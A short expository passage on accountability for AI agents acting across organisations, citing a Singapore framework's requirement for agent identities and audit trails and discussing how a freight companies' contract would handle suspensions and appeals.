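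A company also needs records that connect an action to the person who authorised it. *Trust Without Trusting* reports that a framework Singapore published in January 2026 requires each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and an audit trail of which agent acted under whose authorisation. Such a trail can identify the company that has to answer for a mistake, but it doesn't make the company pay. Reid and colleagues' framework for agents that work across organisations excludes cases in which a person or organisation fails to follow the agreed rules. The freight companies' contract would have to cover those cases and specify who may suspend a member, who hears its appeal and how long its bookings remain valid in the meantime.
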